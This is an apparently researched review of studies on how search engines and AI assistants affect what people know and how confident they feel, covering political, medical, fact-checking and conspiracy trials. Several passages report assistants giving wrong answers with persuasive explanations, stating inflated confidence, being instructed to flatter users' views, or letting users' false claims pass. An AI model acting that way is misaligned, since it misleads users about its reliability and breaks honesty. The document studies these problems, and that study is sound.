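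Some philosophers would say that people who think they know more because they can search aren't always mistaken. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* describes how this argument might extend to online information, so that a person with a phone could count as knowing an enormous number of things. But people who predicted a high score on a test without Google can't be defended this way, because they wouldn't have the online information during the test.

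The ratings are also ambiguous because people differ about what counts as a good explanation. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, gave 166 people up to 15 minutes to explain in writing things like how the heart pumps blood. Each person answered two questions with the internet and two without. They rated how good they expected each answer to be, and afterwards how good they thought it was, on a seven-point scale. Two raters who did not know which answers were written with the internet scored them on a similar scale.

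People overestimated their scores on the first pair of questions by 0.60 points when they could use the internet and by 0.25 points when they could not. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, much smaller than the 0.55 in Pieschl's earlier experiment. It is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one assumes in advance that the internet could not have made people less overconfident. That assumption is defensible because Mattes and Pieschl had predicted that the internet would make people more overconfident, but the evidence is weak.

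Before the second pair of questions, Mattes and Pieschl showed people the scoring scheme, in which the top mark required an answer to cover all the important elements and how they depend on one another. People's answers did not improve, but their ratings came down, and when they used the internet those ratings were now about accurate. Practice could have contributed, since people always saw the scheme after the first pair, but giving the scheme to only some participants produced similar results. Much of what looked like overconfidence was disagreement about how much detail a good explanation needs. This can still do harm, because someone who thinks a thin explanation is good enough will stop searching too early.

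So people may rate their knowledge higher for at least three reasons. They may mistake outside knowledge for their own, assume that tools are allowed, or have a low standard for what counts as knowing. The predictions and the mistakes about sources are good evidence that people do confuse outside knowledge with their own, but the ratings alone are weak evidence of how large that confusion is.

### Confidence in answers people actually gave

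Checking whether people know as much as they think requires their actual answers, which surprisingly few of these studies collected. In the most useful one that did, *Distributed metacognition* (Risko, Koehler and colleagues, 2021), 194 people answered general knowledge questions both from memory and with the internet. They also judged their own accuracy, some before answering and others afterwards.

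People were more overconfident when they used the internet. They were also worse at telling which of their answers were likely to be right, especially when they had to judge in advance. The second problem is harder to correct because trusting every answer a little less doesn't show people which ones to check. Lau and Coiera's students had similar trouble after searching.

This overconfidence is about how accurate people are when they can search, whereas people in Ward's experiments were overconfident about how well they would do without it. The two probably have different causes. Someone who predicts a high score without Google has forgotten how much Google helped, while someone who is too sure of an answer found online has put too much trust in the page or in their own reading of it. A reliable search engine would reduce overconfidence in answers found online, but not people's overconfidence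 in what they know unaided. It might even increase the latter, since people would have fewer failures to remind them of what they don't know.

Risko's team also found that people who were overconfident from memory tended to be overconfident with the internet. Some of the problem therefore belongs to the person. In a third experiment by Flanagin and Lew, with 472 people, those who knew least about trivia overestimated how they compared with others whether or not they had searched. The best performers tended to underestimate themselves, and searching removed that modesty. (Some of this pattern appears in any noisy test, because the people with the lowest scores include some who were unlucky.)

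Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. *Actual and Perceived Knowledge About COVID-19* found that heavy users of social media tended to overestimate their knowledge of the disease more than others did. People who read more online news knew more and thought they knew more. Participants had chosen their own media, as in the 18-country comparison by Van Aelst and colleagues, so people who overrate their knowledge may be drawn to social media.

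Nearly all the other evidence comes from single sessions, usually with trivia questions and people who had used search engines for years. The people told not to search had gone without Google for only a quarter of an hour. The experiments therefore measure what one more search does to someone's confidence, and cannot show what twenty years of searching has done to it. The effect of each search might fade within minutes, or build up until people routinely overrate what they know. It could also shrink with experience, if people without their phones often find they know less than they thought.

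A longer study would ask people at random moments whether they could answer a question unaided, test them immediately, and repeat this for months with and without search. The Beijing experiment lasted long enough, but nobody asked the students to predict how they would do on a quiz without their phones.

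## Trials of AI assistants against search and memory

A search engine gives people a list of pages and leaves them to find the answer, while an AI assistant writes an answer and can discuss it further. Since 2024, researchers have run randomised trials comparing people who use an assistant with people who use a search engine, some other source, or only their memory. Most of the trials measure how accurately people answer with the assistant's help in a single sitting, and a few test them again days later without it.

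Most of these trials also used models from 2024, which are much weaker than the ones people use in late 2026. Results that depend on a model's mistakes may therefore be out of date, though findings about what people ask and what they do with the reply will probably last longer.

### Four political issues in Britain

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The 1,147 participants rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Half the statements were true and half were false. Participants then researched two of these issues, picked at random, with either an AI assistant (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine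 without AI features, and rated the statements again.

Both groups came to agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones. AISI's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, reports this for all four issues. Ratings improved less on the issues people had not researched. People with an assistant took 17.9 minutes on average, about a tenth less than the 19.8 minutes taken by people with a search engine.

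The paper's title claims equal effect, but finding no difference is not enough to show this, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. Researchers who want to show equality first decide which differences would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole plausible range of their estimate lies within those limits. If it does, they can treat the two sources as equal. If it lies wholly outside, the sources differ, and if it lies only partly inside, the question stays open.

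Luettgau's team set the band at −0.05 to 0.05, in the units of its statistical model. The estimated difference between assistant and search engine was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range extends past both ends of the band, so by the usual rule the trial was inconclusive. The team pointed out that the range encloses the band, as though this supported equality, but the rule requires the band to enclose the range. By the team's reading, even a trial of ten people would support equality, because its range would be wide enough to enclose almost any band.

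Even a difference of 0.13 would raise the odds of a higher rating by only about 14%, so neither source is likely to have had a big advantage. Showing that they were equal would have taken about five times as many people, or roughly 5,500, even if the estimate had been exactly zero. This is because the range is 0.22 wide, the band is only 0.10 wide, and ranges narrow with the square root of the number of participants. A later version of the paper narrowed the claim to people who use an assistant to research set topics, but kept the phrase "to the same extent".

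The trial also measured agreement, which mixes accuracy with confidence, so someone who moves from 5 to 6 on a true statement raises the score without changing their mind. In separate trials, the team told GPT-4o to flatter people's existing views or argue for one side. AISI reports that people's knowledge improved even when the assistant was trying to persuade them.

Both tools in the trial differ somewhat from what people use now, because the assistants could not search the web and many search engines now write their own summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that about 18% of Google searches in its 2025 data produced an AI overview. People clicked a result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. Unless researchers switch the overviews off, a trial of "AI against search" will partly compare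 one kind of AI answer with another. The two kinds may not be equally good, since participants in *Can You Tell Me?* did worse on health questions with an AI overview than with plain links.

### Crime, vaccines and ballot measures in America

Unlike the British trial, Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* included a group that had no outside help. Its two nationally representative experiments, one on US crime rates and the other on vaccine safety, randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or neither. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people with Google. Those who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than Google users did, but people probably chose how far to engage, which would make that result harder to interpret.

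In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot with the document it drew on. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 Californians and assigned each person one of three measures from that November's ballot: the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half got the state's official voter guide on screen, and half got BallotBot, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that answered only from the guide. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions with their source in front of them, earning 20 cents per right answer.

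Two of the five questions had answers near the start of the guide. People with the guide got 82% of these right, and BallotBot made no reliable difference. On the other three, whose answers were deeper in the text, people with BallotBot got 89% right, compared with 76% for people with the guide, and were about 10% faster. They were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer.

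Part of the gain is the chatbot's own score, because in about a third of their queries people pasted in the quiz question, which voters at home don't have. In a more realistic test, the researchers asked people to look up something they had wanted to know about the measure. People with BallotBot spent 80% longer on this but were no more likely to say they had found the answer (about 73% in both groups). They did become more curious, with about 12% clicking through to read about the other two measures, compared with 7% of people with the guide.

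Six days later, participants answered three more questions with no source to consult. Both groups got about 66% right, and the plausible range for the difference is about three points either way. A fifth of the original participants had dropped out, and Ash and colleagues had planned for 2,400 people to begin with, but a large lasting advantage for either source is unlikely. People who had gone back to BallotBot in the meantime scored nine points higher than BallotBot users who hadn't, but they may have been more interested, since they had chosen to go back and were older and more often Democrats than the rest.

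### Medical scenarios

In most of the political trials, people knew what they wanted to find out, but someone with a stiff neck and a sudden headache doesn't know which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether assistants help in that situation. Between August and October 2024 they gave 1,298 British adults scenarios written by doctors, such as a patient with a persistent headache. Participants chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

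Only 43% of all responses were right about the level of care, and people with an assistant did no better or worse than people who used their usual sources. People with an assistant were worse at naming relevant conditions. They named one in about a third of cases, compared with a little under half for people who used their usual sources, an odds ratio of 1.76 in favor of the usual sources.

The models did much better without people, almost always naming a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

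| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

About a quarter of the cases were lost between the first row and the second, mostly because people left things out. Bean's team read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which gave the assistant little room to suggest other causes.

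Still more cases were lost between the second row and the third. At most about half of the people whose assistant named a relevant condition then named one themselves. The assistants suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People named an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the assistants' suggestions.

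The assistants also made mistakes of their own. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, the assistant told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean's team also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people using the same assistants. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

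Newer models might do better by asking more questions and stating plainly which condition is most likely, but Bean's team says it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users. Assistants can also misjudge urgency even when they are given all the relevant information. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, on a set of written cases in 2026. It underrated the urgency of 51.6% of the clear emergencies and overrated that of 64.8% of the cases people could have managed at home. No members of the public took part, so any mistakes by users would add to these errors.

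*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot gave people an answer to each question and they could check it elsewhere. Whether they ended up right depended largely on whether the chatbot had been right. Visiting other AI tools helped a little, while visiting ordinary websites made almost no difference. When the chatbot has the whole question, people mostly end up with its answer. In Bean's trial, by contrast, users had to supply the facts and then choose among several suggestions, and good answers were lost in those steps. Levine and Mehrotra's participants had similar trouble using a search engine to diagnose symptoms, so the difficulty may have more to do with the task than with the tool.

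### What people can do once the assistant is gone

An assistant might make people more accurate while they use it, yet leave them no better, or even worse, at working things out unaided. Churina and colleagues tested this with 961 Americans, using Althea, an AI fact-checking assistant built on the model gpt-oss-120b. One group saw Althea's verdict on each claim, along with its sources. A second explored the evidence with Althea's help, choosing whether to look into the source, earlier fact-checks or arguments on either side. A third searched for themselves, and a comparison group read unrelated news.

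Ten days afterwards, participants judged claims again without Althea. Some of the claims were new, and for everyone but the searchers, some were repeats.

| Share of claims judged correctly | First session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read unrelated news | 59% | 49% | 61% |
| Saw Althea's verdict | 84% | 58% | 61% |
| Explored evidence with Althea | 84% | 58% | 59% |
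| Searched for themselves | 73% | – | 77% |

People using Althea were about 25 points more accurate at judging claims than the news readers. Ten days later they were still eight or nine points ahead on the same claims, but they had no advantage on new ones. Exploring the evidence helped no more with new claims than reading a verdict did, although the designers had hoped it would teach people how to check claims.

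The searchers' 77% is the most striking figure in the table but also the least reliable. They joined the study later, without random assignment, and only 46% of them came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. Those who came back may have been keener than those who didn't. The follow-up was an online survey, so people could easily look up answers unnoticed, and those who had recently practised searching may have been the most likely to do so. The searchers could also use any tool they liked in the first session, and Churina's team did not record which ones they used, so some may have asked an AI assistant.

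Two experiments from 2025 support the idea that an assistant can take over work that would have taught people something. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practised maths. Students who used an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems than students without access, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

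Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun had people learn about everyday topics from an AI summary or from web links and then write advice for someone else. Those who read the summary wrote sparser and less original advice, even when the facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the summary readers not having to find the facts and fit them together themselves. Sparser advice isn't necessarily less accurate, so the result is more about depth of learning than accuracy.

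Television's effects depended on what it replaced, and the same rule fits these results reasonably well. In Turkey the assistant replaced practice at the skill the exam tested. In California it replaced searching through a voter guide, which teaches people little about rent control, and a week later neither group remembered more than the other.

People also differ in how much work they do during a conversation. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analysed 397 conversations about politics between 152 people and a chatbot built on Llama 3.1. The researchers told the chatbot to tutor people by helping them reason through news articles without giving them the answers. When it explained more, people gained knowledge only to the extent that they engaged with the explanations. The researchers judged engagement from words that express reasoning or doubt. Longer conversations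 mainly helped people who reflected on what they read and felt able to understand politics.

That pattern would widen the gap between people who like politics and people who don't, but the evidence for it is weak. People shape their own conversations, so a thoughtful person may talk for longer and also learn more for other reasons. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the general point that randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of the assignment, but showing the effect of what they and the chatbot discussed requires further assumptions.

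Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that such a chatbot can also widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. Their 922 participants came from the US and India, and about 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or doctorate, so the result may not hold for the public in either country.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

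Correcting a firm false belief is a harder test than teaching new facts, and ordinary corrections of conspiracy theories tend to have modest effects. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported a much larger effect in *Science*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it in a short written conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later.

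The effects in that paper's two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which would move an average believer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 21st and the 13th, respectively.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why the conversations work by removing possible causes one at a time. Their first experiment used GPT-4 and analysed data from 1,290 people, and the second used GPT-5.2 and analysed data from 903. As before, people wrote down their theory and their reasons. The model restated the theory in one sentence, and people rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers kept only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more. In the first experiment, 1,828 people had described no such theory, so the results apply only to believers.

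Someone selected for rating a theory at 90 may have felt unusually sure that day and would probably give a lower number the next time, whatever happened in between. The second experiment therefore had a control group talk to the AI about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Any fall in that group's belief could not have been caused by the arguments.

The conversations worked about as well when the researchers:

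- told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds;
- presented the exchange as a debate;
- instructed the AI to inform people instead of persuading them;
- roughly halved the length of its replies;
- changed when and how people rated their belief;
- replaced the conversation with one message written for that person.

The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade people without using facts or arguments. In that version the AI still told people that the theory was false, so its assertion alone evidently counted for much less than its reasons did. Telling people about the AI's aims made less difference than we would expect if they had simply been deferring to a machine they thought neutral.

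"About as well" calls for the same caution as the claim of equality in the British trial. Most of the altered versions in the first experiment had only 127 to 164 participants each, enough to give a good chance of detecting a change that halved the effect, but a change that weakened it by a fifth could easily have gone unnoticed. The finding about facts is more secure because the drop was large.

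The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes how researchers used AI conversations to shift people's views on political issues.

### Answering the user's own reasons

Suppose Dora believes the moon landings were faked because the flag in the photographs seems to wave. For a search engine to change her mind, she has to doubt the theory enough to look, choose search terms that don't lead mainly to sites promoting it, open a good page and find the part about the flag. The page's author has to guess which objections readers will have. If the page explains the missing stars and the shadows but leaves out the flag, she can accept all of it and still believe the theory.

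An assistant can start with the flag, explaining that a rod held it out and that, with no air to slow it, the cloth kept swinging after the astronauts let go. If Dora replies that the shadows still look wrong, it can address those next. A knowledgeable friend could do the same, but few friends know enough about every theory a person might believe. Costello and colleagues think people might be about as persuasive as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

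A single message worked about as well as a conversation, so the back-and-forth seems to matter less than fitting the reply to the person. But the researchers had people write down their theory and the evidence for it before the AI replied, whereas Bean's participants had to decide for themselves what to mention and often left out what mattered. An assistant can address only the reasons it has been given, so outside an experiment a conversation may be more useful than this result suggests, if the assistant uses it to ask questions.

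The trials also skipped the step that failed in Malawi, where most students who were sure of a wrong answer never looked it up. Costello's team showed counterarguments to every believer in the treatment groups. In daily life Dora would have to bring up the moon landings herself. She might do so without meaning to check anything, for example by asking for help with a speech that mentions the "fake" landings, and the assistant could then correct her. But research that Churina and colleagues cite suggests such corrections may not happen often. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave AI assistants false claims along with a user's question, the typical reply neither repeated the claim as true nor pointed out that it was false.

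## Do people know how far to trust an AI assistant, and themselves?

When people give an assistant the whole question, they mostly end up with its answer, whether it is right or wrong. To do better, they would have to know which answers to doubt. They would also need a fair idea of how well they are doing, since someone who thinks they got nearly everything right has no reason to check. Studies have found that people are not very good at either judgement.

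### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A language model that chooses between several answers gives each a probability, which users don't see but researchers can often read. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's confidence in the same answers. It used multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions for GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 Americans read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

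For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in their probabilities.

People also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 55% of them right, which people used to better answers would not have expected. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

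In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers's team varied the length of the explanations. People trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong answers come with convincing explanations. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Models also write text piece by piece, so once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation is an argument for it.

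A confident, fluent explanation is a weak sign that an answer is right, because wrong answers often have one too. In an invented example, an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right. It sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, so 76 right answers and 18 wrong ones sound confident. A confident tone therefore raises the chance that an answer is right only from 80% to about 81%.

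Search results give people more evidence for judging an answer, such as the site's name and whether other pages agree. Suppose 80 out of 100 answers are right, and that 80% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones come from a site the person recognises as reliable. Then 64 right answers and 6 wrong ones come from such sites, so an answer from one of them is 91% likely to be right. Real searchers do worse than this, since the people in Allam's vaccine experiment "liked" most of the anti-vaccination results too.

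Many assistants now link to sources, which could restore the cue if people open the links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, and other research finding that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers with references even when the assistant invented the references, but their trust falls once they check.

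### Answers that express doubt

Steyvers's team also had the models begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual probabilities. People's confidence followed the wording closely. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

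But their own final answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. They could tell from the wording that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. Outside the experiment they could have looked up the answer, so a warning might be more useful there.

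*U-Lens* (2026) cites other experiments in which hedges and statements of confidence changed how far people trusted an assistant, how often they agreed with it and how well they did. Such statements help only if the assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. The models were overconfident on average, especially on hard questions, and underconfident on easy ones. Moore and Healy found the same pattern when people estimate their own scores.

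One of the tests gave models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess how long the person would live and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables give the true chance. Models trained to reason before answering had an average calibration error of about 4 points on this test, compared with 15 for the other models.

Tests of models from 2026 give mixed results. The table shows some of the larger gaps, including figures from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) and Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*

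| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets of questions | Eleven models, 2024–25 | 88% | 79% |
| Guessing a lifespan to within a year | The same eleven | 34% | 10% |
| Spotting AI-made portraits | Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 58% |
| Question answering by AI agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 82% |
| Settling open conjectures in mathematics | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

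The mathematics result probably overstates the problem. Khaitan's team had the model choose conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and a list made that way will contain many of its overestimates.

GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 points overconfident in the question-answering test but almost perfectly calibrated on the portraits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the question-answering test when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when it was hard to find. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

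A percentage printed beside each answer could mislead people about as easily as a fluent explanation does. Someone who believes a stated 98% expects two wrong answers in a hundred, but GPT-5.6 Sol would have given them eighteen on the question-answering test. An assistant can also be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another, so people can't apply one correction to every task.

### When the advice is wrong

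*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments on whether AI advice changes people's willingness to admit they don't know an answer. The 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online and a model that nearly always got them wrong.

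In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the assistant and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In one of the later experiments, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 with the assistant, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. The assistant had turned much of people's ignorance into misperception. The same happened when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking, as summaries do above search results. People then declined 1% of the time, against 35% without it.

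Paying people for accuracy helped a little. Some groups gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Those with the assistant consulted it less often and got more answers right than unpaid people who had it. When people were reminded of the money before each question, those with the assistant declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, but paid people without it declined 41% of the time.

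These experiments show how people behave when the advice is bad, but they don't measure how often advice is bad. Three stronger models got most of the film questions right. People who had found assistants reliable elsewhere had some reason to follow this one, though they might have wondered how it could know the colour of a turtle in a little-known Italian cartoon.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people, across three experiments, reasoning problems adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. They secretly controlled whether the AI's answers were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the AI got about 46% of the problems right, while people with it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% when it was wrong. In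 the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed over 90% of the right advice and about 80% of the wrong advice.

On these figures, using the AI raises accuracy if it is right often enough for the 25-point gains to outweigh the 15-point losses:

share of the time the AI must be right = 15 ÷ (25 + 15) = 37.5%

Current assistants are well above the break-even point on most subjects, so following them will usually make people more accurate. That point is a rough estimate because people chose whether to consult the AI. People's confidence is a separate problem. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that it rose even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

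### Whether experience helps

If people learned from an assistant's mistakes, their trust would come to match its accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using undergraduates and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an "advisor" that they were warned might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had said. Only some students were told the right answer after each conversation.

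The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, that conversation was about a question they had been unsure of. In the third, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model was always wrong.

| | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Model wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|
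| Unsure, told the right answers (experiment 1) | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told (experiment 2) | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right, told the right answers (experiment 3) | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and right, not told (experiment 3) | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the right answers learned to trust a bad advisor less, though not to ignore it. Those who didn't see the answers learned nothing that changed their behavior, even though they rated the model that had always been right as making fewer mistakes. (The ten-point difference in the last row could be due to chance.) Trust began high and fell when students saw errors, the reverse of what Jones's team had expected.

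The students could judge the model's answers to some extent even without feedback. In the first conversation, about a question they had been sure of, they adopted the model's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Knowing something about a subject evidently helped them judge an argument about it, as it helped Epstein's voters resist biased search results, but people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know.

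In a fourth experiment, students followed the model 83% of the time and a human advisor 65% of the time. Americans' trust in online information has fallen over the past 25 years, but people can distrust the internet in general and still accept a particular answer.

Jones and colleagues argue that prompt, clear feedback is rare in daily life. A programmer finds out quickly if an assistant's code doesn't run. Someone who asks about a historical event or a politician's record may never find out that the answer was wrong. Their results suggest that experience should teach people how far to trust an assistant's code, but very little about how far to trust its answers on history or politics.

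Other research on repeated use is mostly consistent with this. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found, in three experiments with 2,691 people in total, that using AI made people worse at judging how much time it saves and more likely to use it again. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time despite recognising its faults. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites an experiment by Lu and Yin in which people who got little feedback used rules of thumb that led some to rely on AI too much and others too little.

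### Estimating one's own score

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school entrance exam, then asked how many they had got right. The main group had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. In the second of two studies, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

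| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate of own score |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 |
| Without | 9.71 | 13.62 |

Dividing by 20 turns these into shares, from which overconfidence follows directly:

with ChatGPT: 85.7% − 66.6% = 19.1 percentage points

without: 68.1% − 48.6% = 19.5 percentage points

In the second study, people overestimated their scores by nearly four questions out of 20, with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 questions and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5, so overconfidence was almost unchanged. The first study had suggested that AI roughly doubled overconfidence, but it compared its ChatGPT users with people from an earlier study by other researchers. The second study is better evidence because it had its own comparison group.

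The two groups were probably overestimating different things. In the first study, 59% of people said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Afterwards, people estimated that ChatGPT alone would have got about 17.7 questions right, but it averaged 13.65. People who copy ChatGPT's answers are mostly estimating its score when they estimate their own, so much of people's apparent overconfidence in themselves may be misplaced trust in ChatGPT.

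People who said they understood AI better were slightly worse at estimating their own scores. The correlation is weak, and because they rated their own understanding, some may overrate themselves on everything.

Writing with an assistant can also hide from users how much they know. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a beginner's essay used to read like one, which gave the writer some idea of their level. With an assistant, a beginner can produce an essay that looks like an expert's. A student who rereads it may not notice how little of it they could have written alone.

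Other studies have found that assistants improve calibration or don't change it. BallotBot, for example, reduced confident errors. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners were overconfident with and without an assistant, but those who had one were better calibrated, particularly when they were at least moderately confident.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group did better than it had predicted, perhaps because the test was easier than people expected. People who had not used AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 questions, and people who had used AI without any special features underestimated theirs by 0.5. That difference could be due to chance.

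### Making people stop and think

Assistants can also prompt users to test their own understanding. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) built a system that gave students three ways to use a language model: writing explanations for their future selves, comparing contrasting material, and working with guided hints. Writing explanations made students' judgments of their own understanding the most accurate, but it was harder work. Guided hints produced the most learning without a matching rise in frustration.

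This fits the search-engine experiments in which writing down an answer first reduced overconfidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites similar research on AI advice, in which making people think before they accept an answer may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. Many people would probably switch off a feature that made them do this, just as most people in the programming experiment chose to search before trying the problem themselves.

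## How people use AI assistants, and how often the answers are wrong

In most of the experiments on trust, researchers chose the questions and sometimes made sure the assistant was wrong. The harm wrong answers do in daily life depends on how often people ask assistants for facts, how often the answers are wrong, and what people would have done without an assistant. Surveys and audits give fairly good evidence on the first two, but very little on the third.

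### Who asks, and about what

Luettgau and colleagues, the British team that compared assistants with search engines, also surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. In the previous four weeks, 9% had used a chatbot to find out about politics or current affairs, 54% had used television and 29% had used a search engine. But 32% of chatbot users said they had asked one about politics or current affairs, which is 13% of everyone surveyed.

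The 9% and the 13% should describe the same people over the same four weeks, but they differ because the team asked different questions. For the 9%, it showed people a list of sources and asked which they had used to follow politics. For the 13%, it asked chatbot users which topics they had raised. Someone who once asked a chatbot about immigration might tick "politics" on the list of topics without thinking of the chatbot as a source of political news. The team's summary that 13% of voters sought information relevant to their electoral choice also overstates the result, because the question covered any current affairs in the UK.

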